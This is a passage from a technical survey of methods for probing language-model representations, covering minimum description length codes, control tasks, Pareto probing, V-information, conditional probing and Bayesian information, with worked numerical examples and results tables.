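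Voita and Titov used a prior that favours zero weights, so training also removed hidden units. Their probe for ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training, it kept 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, but 272 and 260 for the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task.

### Sending the labels in blocks

An online code avoids sending any weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, which treats all $K$ classes as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at labels $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, the codelength is

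$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_{S-1}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of bits it takes to send labels $t_i+1$ to $t_{i+1}$ using a probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels from four classes, split into blocks that end at the 100th, 300th and 1,000th label. A uniform code uses $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per label. The table compares two representations, A and B.

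| Labels sent | Labels the probe has learned from | Bits per label, A | Total, A | Bits per label, B | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–300 | 100 | 0.4 | 80 | 1.6 | 320 |
| 301–1,000 | 300 | 0.2 | 140 | 0.8 | 560 |
| All | | | 420 | | 1,080 |

A probe trained on all 1,000 labels may still reach the same accuracy on both representations. That accuracy would not show that the probe needed only 100 labels to predict well from one representation and far more from the other.

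Voita and Titov also split the length of the online code into bits for the labels and bits for the probe. Suppose the final probe on each representation has a loss of 0.15 bits per label. Someone who already had that probe could send all the labels in 150 bits. The remaining 270 bits for A and 930 for B count as bits for the probe.

### Codelengths on ELMo

Voita and Titov obtained these results on the Penn Treebank with their default probe, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The codelengths are in kilobits.

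| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Online code, real tags | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 1, the probe was only 5.6 points less accurate on the control task, but its code was more than five times as long. The variational code gave a similar result, with 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control.

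At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, although the random tags needed a longer code. Voita and Titov comment that "MDL is correct, accuracy is not", where MDL stands for minimum description length. But the accuracy is also correct, because a layer-0 vector depends only on the word. The word fully determines the random tag, but it doesn't settle whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The random tags are therefore more predictable once the probe has learned them, but they take more examples to learn.

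Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes that had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task for eight of the ten probes, but the control code was longer for all ten. At layer 1, the online code for the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. The control code varied much more, from 477 to 790 kilobits, and was generally longest for the smallest probes. So the choice of probe didn't change which task had the longer code, but the size of the gap depended heavily on it. None of the ten probes was linear, so the results don't show whether a linear probe would give the same codelengths.

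The random seed affected accuracy more than codelength. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%). Layer 1's codelength was always well below layer 2's.

Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favoured layer 2. Subtracting the codelength for the real tags from the codelength for the control gives a similar measure, which also favours layer 2, at 602 kilobits against 419 for layer 1. The ranking of the two layers therefore reverses depending on whether we measure how easily a probe can learn the real tags or how much harder the random ones are to learn.

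### Trained and untrained networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. They used seven tasks, mostly from a larger collection of annotated text. The table gives layer-1 results for five of them, with accuracy converted into error rates. In the semantic role task, the probe identifies who did what to whom, and in the coreference task, it determines whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

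| Task | Error, trained / untrained | Reduction in error | Online code (kilobits), trained / untrained | Reduction in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.2% / 4.3% | 49% | 192 / 294 | 35% |
| Phrase types | 13.6% / 22.4% | 39% | 570 / 1,081 | 47% |
| Dependency labels | 6.0% / 9.7% | 38% | 74 / 106 | 30% |
| Semantic roles | 8.1% / 15.6% | 48% | 212 / 365 | 42% |
| Coreference | 7.1% / 9.3% | 24% | 51 / 65 | 22% |

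Voita and Titov present codelength as better than accuracy at separating trained networks from random ones. But in this comparison codelength adds little to the error rate, because training reduced both by about the same proportion. The small increase in accuracy, from 95.7% to 97.8%, means that the probe made about half as many mistakes.

The two codes usually agreed. One exception was coreference at layer 2, where the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65 for the untrained one), but the variational code was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one).

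Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, offer another explanation for the high scores of untrained networks. They examined 17 datasets for ten tasks and found many test items that a probe could answer correctly by memorizing its training data. They removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, with versions of both models with entirely random weights.

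After the easy items were removed, an MLP probe on the Penn Treebank scored 84.3% on BERT and 48.8% on random BERT. Based on the reported drops, the scores before the removal were about 97% and 83%, so the gap grew from about 14 points to 35.5. In 11 of the 17 datasets, removing the items lowered accuracy more for the random networks than for the trained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the test data accounts for much of the similarity between trained and random networks, and that ordinary accuracy can separate them once the easy items are gone.

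The evidence supports this, but the filtered test measures something different. By the paper's count, a probe could have memorised 97% of the Penn Treebank's test words, which leaves about 1,600. The paper describes the removed words as having only one label in training. That can't be the whole criterion, because always giving a word its most frequent tag is right only about 90% of the time. The remaining words must mostly be absent from the probe's training data or have an unusual tag. Many such words appeared in the text BERT was trained on, whereas a random network has had no training. The larger gap therefore partly measures what BERT learned about words that were not in the probe's training data.

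Accuracy alone didn't always show a clear difference between trained and random BERT, either. In one task, probes judged whether two words have a direct grammatical link. On the filtered Penn Treebank, linear probes scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on random BERT. MLP probes scored 86.7% and 80.1%, so only the more complex probe showed a clear advantage for training.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether codelength is useful in principle. For simple model classes and large datasets, a standard approximation is that encoding a model with $p$ weights trained on $n$ examples takes $\frac{p}{2}\log_2 n$ bits. This number is the same for every representation of a given size, so only how well the probe fits the data could differ. However, the approximation is far off for these probes. A linear probe with 46,080 weights and 950,028 training words would need about 458 kilobits, but Voita and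 Titov's entire code for the real tags at layer 1 took 96 kilobits with a much larger probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they don't mean their argument as a general criticism of codelength.

### How the amount of data changes the result

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot a probe's held-out loss against the number of training examples. Ordinary evaluation uses one point on this curve, the loss at the experimenter's dataset size $n$. A perfectly flexible probe's loss with infinite data gives the mutual information. The online codelength is approximately the area under the curve from 0 to $n$, so it also depends on the dataset size.

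They give an example in which the ranking of two representations reverses as the dataset grows. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and its label is 1 when an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1. Representation A is the correct label, flipped one time in ten. A probe on A can be right 90% of the time from the start but never does better. Representation B is the string itself. A learner that can solve linear equations modulo 2 is near chance on B until it has about 100 examples, then works out the subset and makes no more mistakes. Codelength is therefore shorter for A on a small dataset and for B on a large one. Codelength also depends on the learner, because a linear probe would stay at chance on B if the subset had more than one bit.

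The ranking of ELMo's layers also changed with the amount of data. Whitney and colleagues found that with 461 tagged words, layer 0 had the shortest codelength, at 885 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) compared with 1,009 for layer 1. But with 474,838 words, layer 0 had by far the longest, at 92,403 nats compared with 52,649 for layer 1.

A long code can also mean that information is missing rather than hard to extract. If the vectors leave some doubt about the label, every further label adds to the code, even after the probe has learned all it can. This helps explain why layer 0's code was nearly twice as long as layer 1's in Voita and Titov's experiment. They sent the last three quarters of the labels using probes trained on at least a quarter of the data, or more than 237,000 words. The total therefore depends mostly on the loss of well-trained probes, and relatively little on how fast the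 probe learns from its first few examples.

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the loss instead of the dataset. The experimenter chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts how many examples the probe needs to reach it. This is the $\varepsilon$ sample complexity. Their other measure, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the tolerance:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

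Here $L(i)$ is the probe's expected loss after $i$ examples. In the example with 1,000 four-class labels, a tolerance of 0.5 bits gives representation A a surplus of 150 bits, all from the first block. B's surplus is at least 580 bits, and it may grow because B's loss is still 0.8 bits in the last block.

With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the probe needed about 238,000 words on ELMo's layer 1 and about 475,000 on layer 2. On layer 0, it never reached the tolerance. With only 461 words, it didn't reach the tolerance on any layer, so the experimenter would know it was too early to rank them. The ranking can still depend on the tolerance, because layer 0 did best with little data and a more lenient tolerance could put it first. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that both measures depend on the probe and how the experimenter trains it.

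### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) treat accuracy and complexity as separate goals. They train many probes on the same representation and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and the optimal probes form the Pareto frontier.

Pimentel and colleagues summarise a frontier by the area under it, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and the frontier consists of a probe with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 60% and another with complexity 0.5 and accuracy 90%. The area is $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.63$. A third probe with complexity 0.7 and accuracy 85% would add nothing to it. Calculating the area requires a maximum complexity, which the experimenter has to choose if the measure has no natural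 limit. Pimentel and colleagues recommend always showing the full curve as well.

They measure a linear probe's complexity from its weight matrix $W$. Any matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and the amounts of stretching are its singular values, $\sigma_i$. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum:

$$\|W\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

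Adding $\lambda\|W\|_*$ to the training loss favours simpler probes, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the preference stronger.

The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the vectors. Multiplying every vector by ten lets a probe make the same predictions with weights, and therefore a nuclear norm, one tenth as large. Rank stays the same under rescaling and any other invertible change of coordinates, which is the invariance Lee and Kondor required of probes.

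Pimentel and colleagues point out that codelength has a similar weakness, because the number of bits needed to send the weights depends on the prior. Alice and Bob could agree on a prior concentrated around the weights of one particular probe, and that probe would then take almost no bits to send. The ranking of probes can differ even between reasonable priors. A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 and a matrix with the single singular value 5 are equally likely under a standard Gaussian prior, because their squared singular values both sum to 25. But the first is more complex by nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. Pimentel and colleagues mistakenly treat a prior based on the squared nuclear norm as equivalent to a Gaussian one. The online code needs no explicit prior over weights, but its length still depends on the architecture, the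 starting weights and the training procedure.

Their third measure of complexity can compare linear probes with MLPs. They shuffle the labels among all the training tokens, train a probe on the shuffled labels, and use its accuracy on those same tokens as its complexity. A control task instead scores the probe on new sentences. Accuracy on the shuffled labels measures how many arbitrary labels a probe of that kind can memorise, but it again depends on the vectors and the training procedure.

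### Why the simplest probes favoured word codes

Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by nuclear norm. When they allowed only very simple probes, one-hot codes, which identify a word and ignore its context, did better than BERT in all five languages they studied. They argue that a very simple probe can't use much more than a word's identity, which a one-hot code provides directly. Judging representations only by what the simplest probe can extract would therefore lead to the absurd conclusion that one-hot codes contain more grammar than BERT's representations do.

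The comparison wasn't quite fair to BERT, because Pimentel and colleagues trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe but kept BERT's vectors fixed. Training could move words that usually have the same tag close together, and the complexity measure counted only $W$, not these changes. The vectors could also grow while $W$ shrank, which lowers the nuclear norm without changing any prediction. Limiting the rank instead wouldn't solve the problem, because a rank-2 probe can distinguish any number of tags if the word vectors lie at suitable points on a circle.

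We can see how much this mattered because the paper's results include random word vectors that stayed fixed, which identify the words just as well. The table gives Pareto hypervolumes for English part of speech.

| Complexity measure | BERT | fastText | One-hot, trained with the probe | Random, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Rank | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
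| Memorising shuffled labels | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training the word vectors gave one-hot codes a large advantage over fixed random vectors when complexity depended only on $W$. When complexity was measured with shuffled labels, the trained vectors also helped the probe memorise, so its measured complexity rose and the advantage disappeared. The result is still a good argument against choosing probes for simplicity alone, but it is weaker evidence about linear probes on fixed vectors than it first appears.

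### Harder tasks

Pimentel and colleagues think the tasks are a bigger problem than the probes. They built a dictionary of each word's most frequent tag, which was right for 86% of English words. A similar dictionary that looked up dependency labels for pairs of words was right 68% of the time. Tasks this easy leave little room for a contextual representation to show an advantage.

They therefore propose full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to recover the whole tree by finding the head of every word. Their probe passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one treating the word as a possible head and the other as a dependent. It then scores every pair of words and turns the scores into probabilities. When complexity was measured by memorisation of shuffled labels, the hypervolumes were as follows:

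| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Random, fixed | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

In English, BERT's lead over fastText was 0.04 for part of speech, 0.11 for dependency labels and 0.17 for parsing. In Marathi, fastText was slightly ahead. One likely reason is that the Marathi treebank is very small and provides too little training data.

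But the wider gap doesn't show that BERT has learned more syntax. The parser gets information about word order only from the vectors. In "the dog chased the cat", fastText gives both occurrences of "the" the same vector, so the parser has to give them the same head and can't get both right. BERT's vectors can distinguish them simply by containing their positions or neighbours. An untrained BERT's vectors would also contain some of this information, but it wasn't among the baselines. In Hewitt and Liang's similar task, an MLP found most of the heads from an untrained network's vectors.

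Using only linear probes is also harder to justify on more difficult tasks. Pimentel and colleagues found that linear probes parsed less well than MLPs, and took this as a sign that parsing is a suitably difficult task. But an experimenter who therefore switches to an MLP again has to ask how much of the parsing the probe does itself.

### Codelength in recent research

Researchers still use the online code, including on models that don't process ordinary text. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to test for features of speech sounds, and divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength to make results comparable across datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study gender information because ordinary probes' results depend heavily on training settings.

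*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The paper keeps updating one probe on a mixture of new and old examples instead of retraining it from scratch after each block. It also measures the codelength of a control task, which should be no shorter than the uniform code if the probe is selective. Voita and Titov's probes wouldn't meet this standard. At ELMo's first layer, their online code for the control task was about ten times shorter than the uniform code, because each word had the same random tag every time it appeared.

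Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, extend the idea from probes to fine-tuning, which changes the weights of the language model itself. They want to know whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new ability or brings out one it already had. As with probes, good performance after training doesn't settle this. They take the online codelength of the training labels and subtract what the same number of new labels would cost with the final model:

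$$\mathrm{EDL} = L^{\text{online}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. This is close to Voita and Titov's cost of the probe. It is also a practical version of surplus description length, since it replaces the best achievable loss, which nobody usually knows, with the loss the model actually reached.

Labels drawn independently at random for each example can have a large codelength but almost no excess description length. If each of 1,000 examples gets one of four labels at random, independently of everything else, the online code takes about 2,000 bits. The final model still needs about 2 bits for each new label, because the earlier labels don't help predict it, so the excess is near zero. The labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task are also random, but each word keeps its label in new sentences. A model that memorises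 these labels predicts better on the test data, so they would give a large excess.

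## Can information be defined relative to a limited reader?

An intercepted encrypted message contains information about an enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to argue that mutual information is a poor measure for anyone who can't break the cipher. Codelength accounts for a reader's limits by including the probe's complexity. Xu and colleagues instead redefine information to include only what a particular kind of reader can use.

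### V-information

The definition starts from a set of allowed predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, called the predictive family. Each predictor takes a vector and gives a probability for every label. The family could be all linear probes, all MLPs with 50 hidden units, or every possible function. Xu and colleagues require only that the reader can ignore the vector. If a predictor in the family gives some set of probabilities for one input, the family must also contain a predictor that gives those probabilities for every input. Linear probes satisfy this because a probe with all its weights at zero gives the same probabilities for every input, and its bias can set them.

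The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected cross-entropy that the family can reach, or come arbitrarily close to:

$$H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(T \mid R)\big]$$

The V-entropy $H_\mathcal{V}(T)$ is the same quantity for a reader without the vector. V-information is the reduction in bits that the vector brings:

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T) = H_\mathcal{V}(T) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R)$$

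V-information is never negative, because the reader can ignore the vector. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, the best predictor gives the true probabilities and V-information equals mutual information. The arrow in the notation marks direction, which matters for a limited reader. For example, someone with only a public key can compute the ciphertext from the plaintext, but recovering the plaintext from the ciphertext is very hard.

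This changes what a linear probe estimates. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of linear probes and $q$ is the one we trained, its loss splits into three parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \big[H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R) - H(T \mid R)\big] + \big[H_q(T \mid R) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid R)\big]$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader. The first bracket is the information that even the best linear probe can't extract, and the second is the extra loss from imperfect training. Both brackets are errors when the probe is used to estimate mutual information, and more data won't remove the first. When the probe is used to estimate linear V-information, only the second is an error, because the first is part of the quantity being estimated.

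Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information from a sample of $N$ examples. For many families, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many examples halve it. The bound is looser for families that can fit random noise well, which gives small probes an advantage unrelated to whether they "learn the task". The bound also requires a limit on how extreme the predicted probabilities can be, which a linear probe with unlimited weights lacks.

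### How a layer can create usable information

Take the exclusive-or of two entries $x_1$ and $x_2$ again, with four equally likely cases. The label has an entropy of 1 bit, and logistic regression can't reduce that uncertainty. The proof is short. Let $m$ be the probe's score when the label is 1 and minus the score when the label is 0, so that its loss on a case is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$. The scores of any linear probe satisfy $s(0,1)+s(1,0)=s(0,0)+s(1,1)$, so the four values of $m$ add up to zero. The loss is a convex function of $m$, which means that its average is at least its value at the average $m$:

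$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log_2(1+e^{-m_i}) \;\ge\; \log_2(1+e^{0}) = 1$$

The best logistic regression can do is give every case a probability of one half, so the linear V-information is 0 bits.

Yet the score $x_1+x_2-0.5$ classifies three of the four cases correctly. If we double it and use it in logistic regression, the probe gives the right label a probability of 0.73 in those three cases but only 0.05 in the fourth. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing. If the reader may instead divide the cases with a straight line and choose any probabilities for each side, one side can contain only $(0,0)$, whose label is certain, and the other the remaining three cases, two of which have label 1. The average loss is $\frac{3}{4} \times 0.918 = 0.69$ bits, so for this reader the same two entries hold 0.31 bits.

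Now let a layer add the product $x_1x_2$ as a third entry. The weighted sum $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ equals the label in all four cases. With large enough weights, logistic regression can bring its loss as close to zero as we like, so the linear V-information is now 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer. The layer increased the usable information, an increase that the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information.

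The same is true of subject-verb agreement. Two entries that mark the subject and verb as singular or plural give a linear reader no information about whether they agree, but it can read off the answer once a layer has multiplied them. A deep layer can therefore encode more information for a linear reader than the original sentence does. Unlike mutual information, V-information also separates BERT from a table of random vectors, because a linear probe has far too few weights to exploit random vectors for millions of sentences.

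A layer can increase V-information only if it computes something that the reader can't. Suppose that for every predictor $q$ in the family, the family also contains the predictor that applies the layer and then $q$. The reader could then apply the layer to the raw input, so the layer can't increase V-information. A purely linear layer therefore adds no V-information for a linear reader, and multiplying two entries adds none for a reader that can multiply.

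### What a representation adds to a baseline

Experimenters usually subtract a baseline's score from the representation's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can give the wrong answer. For example, a representation might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Because ambiguous words are fairly rare, this representation would score below plain word embeddings, although it contains exactly the information they lack.

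In conditional probing, the experimenter joins the baseline vector $B$ and the representation $R$ into one long vector and trains a probe on it. A second probe gets the baseline joined to zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid B) - H_\mathcal{V}(T \mid B, R)$$

If the reader is unlimited and the baseline $B$ can be computed from $R$, this method gives the same result as simple subtraction, because a reader who has $R$ also has $B$. A linear reader may be unable to recover $B$ from $R$, so the two methods can give different results.

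Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes and took each network's word embeddings as the baseline. Subtracting the losses they report for RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its embeddings, gives these amounts in bits:

| Layer | Part of speech, subtraction | Part of speech, conditional | Dependency labels, subtraction | Dependency labels, conditional | Sentiment, subtraction | Sentiment, conditional |
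|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 | 0.176 | 0.177 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 | 0.060 | 0.076 |

Under baseline subtraction, RoBERTa's advantage over the word embedding on part of speech falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12. With conditional probing, this drop almost disappears. Layer 12 is worse than layer 4 at representing what the word alone reveals about its tag, but it still represents nearly everything that the context added. Concatenating the embedding with the layer's representation lowers the probe's loss from 0.161 to 0.116 bits at layer 12, but only from 0.117 to 0.109 bits at layer 4. For sentiment, the two methods show nearly the same pattern, with a steep fall towards the last layer.

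On ELMo, subtraction gives layer 1 an advantage of 0.20 bits on part of speech and layer 2 an advantage of 0.16. The conditional figures are 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap between the layers narrows from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Hewitt and Liang had left open whether layer 1 scored higher only because it made words easier to identify. This seems to explain about half of the original gap.

These estimates contain some error. In theory, conditional probing can't give a lower value than subtraction, because a reader can ignore the extra input. But at layer 4, conditional probing gives 0.090 bits for sentiment and subtraction gives 0.098, so a difference of 0.01 bits on that task means little.

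Conditioning on a word's own embedding also doesn't account for the neighbouring words, so it doesn't rule out Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis. The result also depends on $\mathcal{V}$. If the baseline contains $x_1$ and the representation contains $x_2$, then under logistic regression the representation adds 0 bits about the exclusive or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, even though together they determine it.

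### Readers who have to learn

V-information assumes that the reader finds the best predictor in the family, however many examples that takes. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, consider this a shortcoming, since what a real reader can extract depends on how much data it has seen. Their reader starts with a prior over a probe's weights, updates it on a set $d_N$ of $N$ labelled examples, and predicts new labels with what it then believes. Bayesian mutual information is

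$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

Both terms are cross-entropies. They measure the reader's predictions against the true frequencies of the labels, so mistaken beliefs add to the loss, and the difference can be negative. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and the reader wrongly believes that they match two times out of three. Without seeing the first coin, the reader's loss on the second is 1 bit. After seeing it, the loss is 1.085 bits, so the first coin provides −0.085 bits of information.

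The data processing inequality fails here too, but for a different reason. In Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample, $y$ is a random count with mean $\mu$, and the label is 1 with probability $\sigma(y-\mu)$. The reader knows this rule but not $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 4 and the count is 3, the true probability is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. A reader who thinks means of 2 and 4 are equally likely averages 0.73 and 0.27 and predicts 0.5, for an expected loss of 1 bit. If the reader is instead given the count with the true mean already subtracted, −1, it predicts 0.27 and its expected loss falls to 0.84 bits. The reader could already subtract, so the processing helps by supplying the mean, which the reader hadn't learned. In contrast, a layer that multiplies two entries helps a linear reader by computing something that reader can't.

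With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the reader's beliefs allow for the true distribution, and otherwise to V-information, under some technical conditions. Codelength instead grows with every label sent.

Pimentel and Cotterell tested three contextual models, fastText and fixed random vectors on part of speech and dependency labels in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. They used 50 training set sizes, from a single example to the whole treebank, and for each size they randomly chose a probe with zero, one or two hidden layers. On English part of speech, random vectors slowly caught up with fastText as the data increased, which is expected if both identify the word. The contextual model ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made information easiest to extract in English. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative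 as fastText.

With very little data, the contextual models gave negative information about English dependency labels, while fastText gave positive information. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a probe with a weak prior easily overfits when the vectors have many entries. Their method probably exaggerates the effect, because they used only the most probable setting of the probe's weights instead of averaging over all the plausible ones. This amounts to ordinary training with weight decay, which tends to make a probe overconfident after a few examples. So the negative values reflect small training sets and this way of training much more than what BERT's vectors contain.

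They also dispute the earlier conclusion, which Pimentel had helped draw, that part of speech is too easy a task for probing. The task was hard with few enough examples, and their curves differed between representations.

### Who chooses the family?

The main objection to V-information is that the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ can determine the conclusion. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the input brings no improvement if the family contains only constant predictors. If the family contains every function, all representations that identify the sentence are equally informative again. Between these extremes, the two exclusive-or entries provide 0 bits for logistic regression, 0.31 bits for the reader who draws a line, and 1 bit for a reader who can multiply. All three figures are correct, so "the representation encodes the label" is a complete claim only if it specifies the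 reader.

V-information can't be used to choose the probe family either. If one family contains another and both can express every constant prediction, they start from the same entropy. The larger family's best loss is at least as low, so its V-information is at least as high. Choosing the family with the most V-information therefore leads back to mutual information. Bayesian mutual information has the same difficulty. Pimentel and Cotterell call it arbitrary to study only linearly encoded information, but they also have to choose a type of probe and a prior.

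Hewitt and colleagues accept that the reasons for choosing $\mathcal{V}$ must come from outside the theory, and they avoid saying which family is correct. They treat the family as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property. For example, Hewitt and Manning had proposed that distances in a syntax tree correspond to squared distances between linearly transformed word vectors, and other researchers then proposed different geometries. A high score with a narrow family is informative because that score would be surprising if the network lacked the proposed structure. A low score is evidence against that hypothesis but provides little evidence about any other.

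Sometimes a representation has an actual reader, such as a linear classifier that a company plans to run on a model's activations. Linear V-information is then the right measure of what that classifier could achieve. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) justifies the measure by what downstream models can exploit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also treats usable information as relative to an observer, and describes a version for single examples that is negative when the observing model would predict better without the input. Having an actual reader is a sound reason for choosing a family of probes, but the result concerns that reader and not the network that produced the representation.

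For claims about the network, the most natural reader is the component that receives the vector next. Pimentel and colleagues chose their attention-head probe on this basis. The probe could extract between 82% and 90% of the estimated information about English syntax trees in three trained models, but far less in an untrained BERT.

This rule leaves less to the experimenter's judgment, but the experimenter still has to choose a family, because the same vector may go to several attention heads and an MLP block, each with its own. The probe also needed a final step that turns attention weights into probabilities for whole trees, which no attention head performs. V-information also describes the best predictor in a family, whatever the network itself does. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes two systems with the same 1 bit of V-information about a target, one of which always classifies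 it correctly while the other is wrong half the time.

Convention is a weaker reason for using linear probes, but it is often enough. If everyone uses them, scores for different layers are at least comparable, and Hewitt and colleagues' finding about RoBERTa depends only on that comparability. The finding is still about linear probes, and the layers might rank differently with another family of probes.

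Recent work has looked for less arbitrary limits. Lee and Kondor derive the allowed families from symmetry, but this leaves the degree of the polynomial open. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) limits the reader's running time instead of naming a type of predictor. It finds the program that gives the shortest description of the data within the time limit, then counts the program's bits as structure and the remaining bits as unpredictable. A time limit applies to every kind of predictor, but someone has to set it, and a longer limit can reveal structure in data that seemed random, such as an encrypted message.

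Experiments that intervene on a network face the same choice. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, causal abstraction maps the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, changes those activations, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% agreement on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, but they can still give unfaithful results. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found linear maps that passed the test on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition by joining two directions that the model doesn't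 normally connect.

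## What does a linear probe show about how information is arranged?

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally represent features as directions. Researchers rely on it when they conclude from a linear probe's success that a network represents a property as a direction. The hypothesis draws heavily on an observation about word vectors, that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". This pattern holds better on some tests than on others. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of one collection of analogies but less than 30% of a larger one.

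Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a line and that a model's state is a sum of the few features active at that moment.

Lee and colleagues define linear representation in a way that lets an experiment refute a claim about it. A property is linearly represented at a layer if some weight matrix and bias predict it there, on a stated dataset, with an expected loss below a stated tolerance. A good held-out score is direct evidence for this. But people often mean the stronger claim that the property is one of the main axes along which the network's vectors vary. Suppose a vector has 1,000 unrelated entries with equal variance, and one of them records whether a sentence is about sport. A linear probe can predict sport perfectly, even though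 sport accounts for only a thousandth of the variance.

### Linear readout from random features

A layer with random weights can make a property linearly readable. If we pass the two entries from the exclusive-or example through many hidden units with random weights, some weighted sum of those units almost always gets all four cases right.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give the general argument. Let $z(x)$ be a number to predict from an image $x$, such as an object's horizontal position, and let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be a feature computed with random weights $\omega$. Suppose $z$ is smooth enough to equal a weighted average over all possible random features:

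$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)]$$

A layer of $d$ random features is a sample from this average, so a linear probe can estimate it:

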